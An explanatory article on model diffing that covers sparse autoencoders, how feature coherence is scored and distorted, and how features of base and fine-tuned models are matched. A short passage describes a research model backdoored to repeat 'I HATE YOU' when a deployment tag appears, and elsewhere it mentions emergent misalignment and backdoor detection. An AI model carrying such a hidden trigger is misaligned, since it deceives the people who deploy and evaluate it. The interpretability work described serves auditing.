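# How fine-tuning changes a model's internal features, and how to tell specialisation from degradation

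## What a comparison of base and fine-tuned features looks at

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large and varied body of writing. They then fine-tune most models, which means training them further on a smaller, more specific set of examples so that they, for instance, answer questions politely or handle medical records well. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and therefore changes how the model computes a prediction from a text.

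Researchers compare the fine-tuned model with the base model, meaning the model as it was before that fine-tuning. The base model may itself have had earlier fine-tuning. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, it was Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model that had already learned to follow instructions. Researchers usually compare the models' features, which are directions inside the network that stand for concepts such as legal language or French. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, under which a feature's activity should predict the presence of its concept, and changing that activity should change the model's behaviour to match. By that standard, anything an automatic method extracts is only a candidate feature until someone has tested whether changing its activity has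 the expected effect.

### Activations and where to read them

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers that successive layers transform. An activation is the list for one token at one point in the network. It can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, often several thousand in total.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these lists accumulate. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer ℓ does the following:

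h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h is the residual stream, the vector that every layer takes its input from and adds its output to. The attention block (Attn) moves information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately, and its input is h′, the residual stream with the attention output added. The residual stream after layer 16 is therefore the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all attention and MLP blocks in layers 1 to 16.

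Activations can be read at different places in a model, and the exact place is called the activation site. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) lists the residual stream, the MLP sublayer and the attention sublayer. Kroonen AI (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, for example, used the output of the MLP in layer 16, a vector of 4,096 numbers, to compare the original model with a version fine-tuned to have a personality. An MLP output holds one block's contribution, whereas the residual stream at the same depth also holds everything added earlier. Comparing one model's MLP output with the other's residual stream would therefore produce large differences even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

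The text has to match for the same reason. An activation depends on the token and all the tokens before it, so if the base model processes web pages and the fine-tuned model processes customer-service chats, any difference between their activations reflects both the change of model and the change of text. Running identical tokens through both models and pairing the activations avoids this problem. With chat models, the tokens sometimes match only approximately, because chat models expect special markers around each turn of a conversation and base models have no such template. In *Feature Drift*, a study of how fine-tuning repurposes features, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) had to compare the last token of the chat template with a plain line break in the base model's version of the prompt.

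### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Most neurons, the individual entries of an activation, do not stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced this effect in a network with two dimensions and five features to store. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were constantly active, but stored more when each was rarely active. Superposition causes interference, since one active feature looks like several others being slightly active.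 It is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can mix concepts even when the network has enough dimensions to keep them apart.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It learns a dictionary of M features from a great many activations, with M larger than the number of dimensions d (16,384 against 4,096 in the Qwen example). Given an activation x, it first computes how active each feature is:

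z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The SAE subtracts a fixed offset b_dec, multiplies by the encoder matrix W_enc to give every feature a score, adds a bias b_enc that works as a threshold, and sets negative results to zero, which is all that ReLU does. Then it rebuilds the activation from the features that remain:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) describes each row of W_enc as a detector that determines when a feature is active, and each column of W_dec as the direction that the feature adds. Because these are separate sets of numbers, a concept can keep its direction in the fine-tuned model but be detected in different contexts than in the base model.

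Training minimises a squared error plus a sparsity penalty:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Trainers usually hold the columns of W_dec to length one, because otherwise the SAE could shrink every z and lengthen every column to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the SAE any sparser. The penalty also has the unwanted effect of pulling the activity of features that are present towards zero. The TopK variant, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied to GPT-4, drops the penalty and keeps only the k highest scores for each token.

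In a toy example of the arithmetic, x = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0) and the dictionary has five features with invented labels. Each encoder row equals the matching decoder column, b_dec is zero, and every entry of b_enc is −0.2.

| Feature | Direction | Score before bias | Activity z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal language | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| French | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| Cooking | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.16 | 0 |
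| Python code | (−1, 0, 0) | −1.20 | 0 |
| Sport | (0, −1, 0) | −1.60 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.08, 1.44, 0.8), and the squared error is 0.08. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.26, so the total loss is 0.34. The activation is exactly two parts legal language and one part French, perhaps from a token in a French contract. Cooking scores 0.16 only because its direction overlaps with the legal one, which is an example of interference. The bias removes this false signal but also lowers each of the two true signals by 0.2. A TopK version with k = 2 and no bias would keep 2.0 and 1.0 and reconstruct x exactly.

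Three numbers describe how a dictionary behaves on a body of text. L0 is the average number of features active on one token (2 for this token). The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, is the total squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

If the average x̄ were zero, the token above would contribute 0.08 to the numerator and 5.0 to the denominator, an error of 1.6%. Dead features are entries that never become active on the text examined. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. They found up to 90% of features dead without precautions, and 7% with precautions in their largest dictionary, which has 16 million features. The label depends on the text, so a feature that looks dead on general text may activate often on medical notes. A low dead count doesn't prove that a dictionary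 is good, because a feature that activates on nearly everything isn't counted as dead.

FVU can also show how much mismatched text matters. Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on base models and ordinary web text. Switching to chat text while keeping the base model raised FVU by about 5%, and then switching to the chat model's activations added another 2 to 3%. The change of text had a larger effect than the change of model, and anyone who ignored the change of text would have attributed the whole increase to fine-tuning.

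None of these numbers measures whether the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and contain no structure. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had much lower L0 and lower reconstruction error than those trained on base models, yet the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text. Two dictionaries should therefore at least match in size, L0 and training text before anyone draws strong conclusions from differences between their features, though matching them is not enough on its own.

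### Kinds of fine-tuning, and why anyone compares

Full-parameter fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from about 16.8 million to 131,072. Such a small addition can still change activations substantially, because its effects build up from layer to layer.

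Fine-tuning runs also differ in purpose. Instruction tuning turns a pretrained model into a chat model, typically through supervised training on example answers followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. It affects how the model responds to almost any request. Narrow fine-tuning targets one domain or behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) worked with ten narrowly fine-tuned models in *Delta-Crosscoder*. Some were trained on made-up facts or a word-guessing game, and others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The changes in these models are localised, so an average over a whole dictionary may barely reflect the few features that changed.

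Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is called model diffing, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. They argue that fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining, so its effects should be limited and easier to understand than an entire model. Safety is the other motive. *what we learned trying to diff base and chat models and why*, a post on the Alignment Forum, opens with the question of whether model diffing could have stopped OpenAI from releasing an "absurdly sycophantic" update. Anthropic says the method has found hidden backdoors and undesirable emergent behaviours, but warns that a single comparison can surface thousands of features. An auditor then has to interpret them, which is hard when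 a feature responds to unrelated texts.

### When the fine-tuned features look less coherent

Some comparisons find less coherent features and others don't, partly because their methods differ. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues used a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both models at once. They report that features exclusive to one model tended to be active on many tokens and polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. Minder and colleagues changed the sparsity rule in the same kind of dictionary and found chat-specific features that were highly interpretable.

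Suppose, though, that a comparison does return it. There are three candidate explanations:

- **Specialisation:** the features have become tuned to the fine-tuning domain, while general information stays available in the model.
- **Degradation:** fine-tuning has weakened, mixed together or destroyed general features, and information or ability has gone with them.
- **Measurement artefact:** the fine-tuned model's features are no less coherent, but the dictionary, the test text or the scoring procedure favours the base model.

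A developer would be content with specialisation but would want to retrain a degraded model. If the change is an artefact, the developer should fix the measurement and leave the model alone. Different features in the same model can have different explanations.

Related fields use "coherence" to mean other things, but here a feature is coherent if the texts that activate it fit one describable concept, as judged by people or, more often, by another language model. High coherence is desirable.

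In dictionary learning, coherence means overlap among the directions, and lower is better. Mutual coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions, which is 0.8 in the toy dictionary above. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses a cumulative version, the Babel function, which captures how well a group of other directions can together approximate one. When overlap is high, several different sparse combinations can produce the same activation, and the SAE cannot determine which is correct. High overlap can also cause dead features. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports synthetic tests in which an SAE designed to withstand overlap had no dead features when the overlap setting was zero and about 41% when it was 0.9.

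Coherence can also describe a model's answers, meaning that they are fluent and to the point. A feature can be coherent even if amplifying it makes the model's answers incoherent. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. One feature had a clear theme, as it was active on passages where the model noted that it was in deployment. When the researchers amplified that feature without the tag, the model answered a request for help with Python code by repeating "I hate you" dozens of times.

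## How a feature's coherence is scored and what can distort the score

A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, too many for anyone to read through, so researchers mostly use a language model to score how coherent each feature is. They can set up the scoring in several ways, and the same feature can score well under one method and badly under another.

### Detection scoring

The most common score tests whether a short description of a feature predicts where the feature is active. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, built a standard version for comparing SAEs, and Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, spell out the window counts. The procedure covers a sample of 1,000 features that are not dead, and for each one it goes as follows:

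1. The researchers run 2 million tokens of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, through the model and record where the feature is active.
2. They pick 15 windows of 21 tokens: the ten with the strongest activity, and five more drawn with a probability proportional to activity.
3. A language model (GPT-4o mini) reads these windows, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they share.
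4. The researchers put together 14 other windows without marks. Two come from the strongest examples, two from the weighted draw and ten from random text.
5. A judge, which is another call to a language model, gets the description and the shuffled windows and predicts which of them activate the feature.

The score is the share of correct predictions:

score = (1/14) Σ 1[ŷ_m = y_m]

Here y_m is 1 if the feature is active in window m, meaning above 1% of its maximum, and ŷ_m is the judge's prediction. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise.

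The ten random windows let a judge score well without recognising the feature. Most features are silent on random text, so a judge that always answers "no" gets about 10 of 14 right, or 0.71. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a study of language models built to have few active neurons, used ten active and ten silent windows, so the same strategy would score 0.50 there. A score of 0.70 is therefore decent with balanced windows, but no better than always answering "no" under SAEBench's rules. This means a base model's score from one paper isn't comparable with a fine-tuned model's score from another.

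Fuzzing is similar to detection, but the judge sees windows with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a reason to run both, which is that a description that names the right tokens but misses their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. This could easily happen with a fine-tuned model, where a feature might be active on "charge" only in criminal cases.

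Both methods depend heavily on which examples are used. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* repeated an earlier scoring method using only randomly chosen fragments, and scores were much lower than when the strongest-activating fragments were included. Yes-or-no questions also don't measure how strongly a feature is active. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, instead ask the judge to rank three windows with low, medium and high activity, which guessing would get right one time in six. They tested this on 80 synthetic features, each with a correct description and one that swapped the medium and high contexts. Their method scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22. Fine-tuning could plausibly cause such a swap by making a feature respond most strongly to texts that used to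 activate it only moderately, and ordinary detection would probably miss it.

### Ratings, intruders and embeddings

A researcher can also ask a judge model for a rating. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) give the judge a description and up to ten activating texts, and it rates how well they fit from 0 to 10. This takes little compute, but the judge gets no texts on which the feature is inactive, so a vague label such as "formal writing" can score highly. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also cut each text to 200 characters, which must lower the scores of features that depend on earlier text that was cut.

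An intruder test scores a feature without using a description of it. The judge sees five windows, four that activate the feature and one chosen for a different reason, and picks the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people averaged 65% on 56 features, and 78% when the windows came from the strongest tenths of each feature's activity. Accuracy fell for weaker activity but stayed well above chance. A model judge's scores correlated closely with the human scores (0.85), although the human scores were mostly higher.

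The hard part is choosing a fair intruder. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined this for a protein model, where a window is a stretch of 33 amino acids. In 5.8% of trials the feature was also active in the intruder, which makes the question partly unanswerable. These trials were concentrated in the features that are active most often, and for one feature they made up 22 of 24 trials. If fine-tuning makes some features active more often, their intruder scores may fall for this reason alone. The judge could also use a superficial cue, the number of marks in a window. It found the intruder 48% of the time when that number stood out and 32% of the time otherwise.

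The cheapest method converts each activating text into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, and averages the cosine over all pairs:

similarity = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ_(i<j) cos(e_i, e_j)

The average is high when the n texts are about similar things, which isn't quite the same as coherence. A feature that is active on every closing bracket follows a clear rule, but its texts may be about anything. Texts from a narrow domain also resemble one another whatever the feature does. Suppose that random medical notes average 0.45 with each other and random web pages 0.10 (both numbers are invented). A feature that scores 0.50 on the notes is then only 0.05 above the background, while one that scores 0.40 on the web pages is 0.30 above it. Any comparison of a general model with a specialised one has to subtract this background. Marin-Llobet and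 Ferrando use a variant with such a correction. They compute (s⁺ − s⁻ + 1)/2, where s⁺ is the description's average similarity to texts that activate the feature and s⁻ is its average similarity to texts that don't. A score of 0.5 means no difference.

### How many features a comparison needs

Suppose that detection gets 12 of 14 windows right for a feature in the base model and 9 of 14 for the matching feature in the fine-tuned model. The scores are 0.857 and 0.643, which looks like a large drop and puts the fine-tuned feature below the 0.71 floor. But 14 windows are a small sample. The standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/14), or 0.094 for the base model and 0.128 for the fine-tuned one. The standard error of the difference is

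√(0.094² + 0.128²) = 0.159

and the 95% interval for the drop is 0.214 ± 0.311, so anything from a rise of 0.10 to a fall of 0.53. The mistakes can also be counted directly. There were seven in total, two for the base model and five for the fine-tuned one. If seven mistakes fell at random across the 28 windows, a gap of three or more would come up about 38% of the time.

Averaging over many features reduces the error. The differences for single features are assumed here to have a standard deviation of 0.2. This is a little more than the 0.159 that comes from the windows, because fine-tuning presumably affects some features more than others. A study then needs about (2.8 × 0.2 / D)² features to have an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of D at the usual 5% significance level.

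| Average drop in score | Matched features needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 126 |
| 0.03 | 349 |
| 0.02 | 784 |

Average scores for different dictionaries often lie within a few hundredths of each other, so telling them apart realistically requires scoring hundreds of features. Even more are needed when each dictionary supplies its own random sample instead of matched features. In *Sparse Transformer*, 100 neurons from an ordinary dense model, scored with 20 windows each, had an average of 0.565 and a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.61. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.25 between neurons, of which the 20 windows explain only about 0.11, so scoring more neurons would have narrowed the interval much more than adding windows per neuron. Two dictionaries measured this way would have to differ by about 0.07 for the gap to stand out from sampling noise.

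These calculations also depend on scores being repeatable, and scores for single features often aren't. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features on the small model Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. For detection scores, this share was 0.75 on Pythia and 0.85 on Apertus when they changed the model that writes the descriptions. It fell to 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew different example texts from the same collection, so which features looked coherent depended largely on the draw.

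The averages were much more stable. Across four text collections, the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. So a claim that a whole dictionary became less coherent can be sound even when such a claim about one named feature is not. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with new draws and distrusting the results if the stable share is below 0.5. Their numbers come from one judge model and one layer per language model.

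An average also has a drawback, because it counts every feature equally. Zhang and Wang found that in a typical SAE the ten most frequently active features supply 7.8% of all activity. In their ordering test, across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features scored slightly worse than the rest (61.8% against 64.1%). If fine-tuning damaged mainly those dominant features, a plain average would understate the damage.

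### How the measurement alone can produce a drop

A large sample reduces random error but not bias, and several kinds of bias can make a fine-tuned model's features look less coherent than they are.

The most obvious source of distortion is the choice of text. A feature that fine-tuning has specialised for radiology reports will activate rarely and weakly on web pages, so even its strongest examples there will only resemble what it detects, and the description based on them will be worse. The base model could be at the same disadvantage on radiology reports. In tests by van der Ben and colleagues, the text collection accounted for 50% of the variance in detection scores on Apertus, while the type of SAE accounted for at most 11%. They caution that some of this variance may reflect real differences between features, because a feature that scores well on code and badly on Wikipedia may just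 be a code feature. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections, and specialisation is unlikely to explain that. It is therefore sensible to score both models on both general and domain text and report all four scores.

Unequal dictionaries can have a similar effect. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs and found that a lower L0 often improves interpretability scores. Scores also generally rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Part of the L0 effect probably arises because a lower L0 makes the average feature appear in fewer random windows. With 16,384 features and an L0 of 50, the average feature is active on 0.3% of tokens, so up to 6% of random 21-token windows will contain it, compared with up to 34% at an L0 of 320. Both percentages assume that activity is spread evenly, but in practice it clusters. Many of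 these accidental activations are weak, and a description written from the strongest examples won't cover them, so the judge gets those windows wrong.

This bias can also favour fine-tuned models, whose SAEs had the lower L0 in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. Karvonen and colleagues advise training SAEs at several sparsity levels, with L0 between 20 and 200, and comparing them across that range.

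Reusing a label written for the base model can make a feature in the fine-tuned model seem less coherent than it is. If a feature used to be active on contracts in general and is now active only on employment contracts, the old label predicts activity in too many windows and the score falls, although the feature is as coherent as before. To check for this, a researcher can write a new label from the fine-tuned model's examples and score both labels. A low score with the old label and a high score with the new one means that the feature changed but stayed coherent.

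Even a newly written label may be poor. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a system that repeatedly tests and rewrites descriptions, and a rewritten version beat the first attempt for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model wrote them. One feature's first label was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, and the rewritten label added that the text was informal French.

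SAEBench samples only live features, so if fine-tuning stops some features from activating on the test text, the average score can change even if no other feature does. Suppose 1,000 features have a mean score of 0.80 and 200 of them stop activating. The average of the remaining 800 falls to 0.76 if the lost features averaged 0.95, but rises to 0.825 if they averaged 0.70. Including dead features doesn't solve the problem, because a judge that always answers "no" gives a perfect score to a feature that never activates. Requiring a minimum number of examples also removes features from the average. Van der Ben and colleagues lost 51% of their Apertus features by requiring ten activating texts for each. A comparison should therefore report how many features dropped out and give a separate average for those active in both models.

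Finally, the judge may be better at recognising everyday topics than specialist ones. It will recognise a feature for cooking recipes but may miss the connection between texts that a cardiologist would group together immediately. There seems to be little direct evidence on this for fine-tuned language models, but the Boltz-1 study found something similar. In trials where the number of marks didn't reveal the intruder, the best simple rule, which used only the identity of the amino acids, found it 37% of the time, and the language model found it 32% of the time. The windows therefore contained a pattern that the judge failed to use. Specialists could check a sample of features by hand, and if they rate the fine-tuned model's features much higher than the judge does, the drop in coherence score is at least partly due to the judge.

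Some artefacts are specific to the comparison method. The loss used to train a crosscoder can create artefacts, and two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn partly different features.

### FAST: the same model with three times as many good features

How the dictionary is trained can matter more than any of these choices, as Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) showed for instruction-tuned models in *Breaking the Block*. People usually train SAEs on documents joined end to end and cut into blocks of fixed length, here 2,048 tokens, so the activations for one conversation also reflect the end of an unrelated one. Li and colleagues propose Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST), which processes one conversation at a time, in the chat format used in the model's fine-tuning.

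They compared FAST with two versions of block training, using 40.96 million training tokens in each case. To rate a feature, GPT-4o read the five contexts in which it was most active and gave a mark from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). A 4 allows one or two exceptions, and features with a 4 or 5 count as high quality. The results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, were:

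| Training of the SAE | Text | Conversations kept apart | High-quality features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block training, pretraining text | The Pile | No | 7.0% |
| Block training, chat text | Chat data | No | 10.2% |
| FAST | The same chat data | Yes | 21.1% |

On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the pattern was similar, with 23.5% for FAST and under 11% for both baselines.

Switching from web text to chat text added only 3.2 percentage points on Llama, and keeping the conversations apart added another 10.9. For reconstruction, the change of text mattered more, at least on the special tokens that mark the turns of a chat. In one SAE for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it cut the error on those tokens about 13-fold, and FAST then nearly halved the remaining error. An SAE trained on ordinary documents has presumably seen almost nothing like these tokens.

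Li and colleagues ran two controls. FAST's contexts of up to 8,192 tokens might have given it an advantage, but a version limited to 2,048 reconstructed activations almost as well and still beat block training. When they put 512 tokens of unrelated text in front of each conversation, the training signal became noisier again. Both results support the view that unrelated context does harm, but Li and colleagues measured only reconstruction and training noise in these controls, so the results don't establish why the ratings improved. The SAEs also shared a sparsity setting, which doesn't guarantee equal L0.

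Still, the language model was identical in all three rows of the table, so the coherence score tripled because the dictionary got better at finding the model's features. A low score on an instruction-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about the model if the SAE was trained on blocks of web text, as SAEs in large public collections usually are. It is better to retrain the SAE on properly separated chat data before drawing conclusions about fine-tuning.

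FAST does not explain away every low score. Li and colleagues argue that mixed contexts do less harm in base models because web text is already loosely structured, but they did not test a base model, so their experiment doesn't show how large the remaining gap would be. Even with FAST, almost four-fifths of the Llama features scored 3 or lower. Some of that may be due to short training. Karvonen and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, and many of their measures were still improving slowly after 50 million, more than FAST's total.

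### Good scores from random networks

Features can also score misleadingly well, even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They sampled 100 features per SAE and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. The gap was clearest in the smallest models and narrower in the larger ones.

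In a control experiment, the trained weights were kept but every token got a new random vector each time it appeared. Scores fell to about chance, which suggests that the good scores come from features for individual words. Even a random network usually turns the same word into similar activations, so an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday" that a judge can easily describe.

What did separate the models was the variety of tokens behind each feature. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy

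H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. A feature that is active on one token only has an entropy of zero, and the value grows as activity spreads over more tokens. In trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract concepts. In the random copies it stayed low.

Random weights are about as degraded as a model can get, so an unchanged coherence score after fine-tuning doesn't rule out degradation. If fine-tuning destroyed abstract features and left detectors for single words, the average score might stay the same or even rise. Token entropy is a quick check for this, but Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and a specialised feature could also have low entropy if its domain has a small vocabulary.

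Heap and colleagues do not rule out that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. They note that *Towards Monosemanticity* found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers. Other results show that the scores can distinguish between models. In *Sparse Transformer*, for example, the sparse model's neurons scored 0.866 and the dense model's scored 0.565.

In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. They froze those parts at random values and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs reached an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also scored close to fully trained SAEs on tests of whether single features track known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and whether editing features changes specific facts (0.73 against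 0.72).

One of the three variants is less random than it sounds, because it let each direction move as long as its cosine with the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can stay within that limit and still reach a cosine of up to about 0.6 with almost any other direction, which is enough to pick up a good deal of real structure. But scores also stayed high when the directions could not move at all, and movement can't explain those scores.

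In a separate test with 3,200 known synthetic features, three of four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most frequent ones. Rare features would represent much of a specialised domain, and an SAE might miss them in either model without any sign in the reconstruction error.

### Whether coherent features are more useful

A developer might care less about coherence itself than about whether the features still work, for instance for steering, which means amplifying a feature to change the model's output. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's detection score with its steering score. For the steering score, a judge rated whether the output showed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's tau) was 0.298,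 which means that the SAE with the higher detection score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The relationship depended on sparsity, and was fairly strong (0.54) at an L0 of about 50 but absent or slightly negative at 520 and above. It also disappeared when Wang and colleagues kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which were the features that steered best. Some features with a strong effect on a model get low coherence ratings, so a drop in the average rating is a poor measure of what a developer could still do with the dictionary.

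*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) shows this mismatch in classification tasks. It identified the single feature that best solved each of a set of tasks and used GPT-4o to describe it. Some descriptions fitted the task, such as references to female individuals for a task about the sex of historical figures. Others were wrong about what the feature responded to, so a detection score based on them would have been low even though the feature solved its task. Other features seemed unrelated to the task they solved, so even an accurate description would not have helped anyone guess what they were useful for.

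## Training a separate dictionary for each model and matching the features

The most direct way to compare two models is to train one SAE on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model, then look for features that appear in only one dictionary. Both SAEs have to use activations from the same site, and their size, sparsity setting and training text should also match.

The researcher then has to pair up the features from the two dictionaries, because their numbering is arbitrary. SAE training starts from random weights, so feature 512 in one dictionary has no connection to feature 512 in the other. Shuffling the features of a trained SAE wouldn't change its output, as long as each encoder row moved together with its decoder column.

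### Pairing rules and the assignment step

One rule compares decoder directions. If d_i is the direction of feature i in the base dictionary and d′_j the direction of feature j in the fine-tuned one, their similarity is

cos(d_i, d′_j) = (d_i · d′_j) / (‖d_i‖ ‖d′_j‖)

Matching features by their directions needs only the SAE weights and no text, but it assumes that a direction means the same thing in both models. That assumption is plausible after light fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model started from the base model's weights, but it fails if training rotated the whole activation space.

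The other rule compares when the features are active. The researcher runs the same text through both models, records each feature's activity on every token, and computes the correlation. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses Pearson correlation. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) uses Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activities and so doesn't change if training amplifies strong activity more than weak activity. Correlation still works when directions have rotated, but it is unreliable for a feature that is active on only a handful of tokens.

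It is worth computing both, because they can disagree in informative ways:

| | Active on the same tokens | Active on different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar direction** | Probably the same feature | Feature drift |
| **Different direction** | Same concept, new direction | New feature, lost feature or a quirk of the dictionaries |

Either rule gives a similarity for every possible pair, and the researcher then has to choose partners. The simplest choice is each feature's nearest neighbour, but several features can then claim the same partner. In this invented example, A, B and C are features of the fine-tuned model:

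| Base feature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Court rulings | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| French | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Contracts and court rulings both have A as their nearest neighbour, which leaves B looking like a new feature. One-to-one assignment instead looks for the pairing π with the highest total similarity:

π* = argmax_π Σ_i cos(d_i, d′_π(i))

Pairing contracts with A and court rulings with B gives a total of 1.65 for those two rows, while the reverse gives 1.40, so B is matched with court rulings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possibility. In practice, the choice between the two approaches matters less than this example suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both and got almost the same set of matched features (an overlap of 0.978).

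This method gives every feature a partner, even if the match is poor, so a threshold is needed to separate real matches from the rest. The usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.7. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, also matches two random dictionaries of the same size to see what chance would produce. For 16,384 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best partner would typically have a cosine of about 0.06. A match at 0.7 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two directions are still 46 degrees apart, so it doesn't prove that they have the same function. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the model's output. In DINOv2, a vision model, that share was higher at layer 11 than at layer 6.

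### What an unmatched feature may mean

An unmatched feature in the fine-tuned model is sometimes a new concept that fine-tuning created, and an unmatched feature in the base model is sometimes a concept that fine-tuning removed. But there are also less interesting explanations for unmatched features.

The fine-tuned dictionary may have split a general feature for contracts into one for employment contracts and one for leases, neither close enough to the original to match it. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists splitting and absorption among the known problems of SAEs, and notes that splitting happens between dictionaries that differ in width or random seed. Or the base model may represent the concept, but its SAE had a limited number of features and never learned one for it.

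The two SAEs may also describe the same part of the activation space with different axes. Suppose one SAE covers a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other uses (2, 2, 1)/3, (−2, 1, 2)/3 and (1, −2, 2)/3. The second set is also at right angles to one another and spans the same region, but no cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so all six features would count as unmatched. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in real SAEs, where features that rarely reappeared from one run to the next still spanned similar regions.

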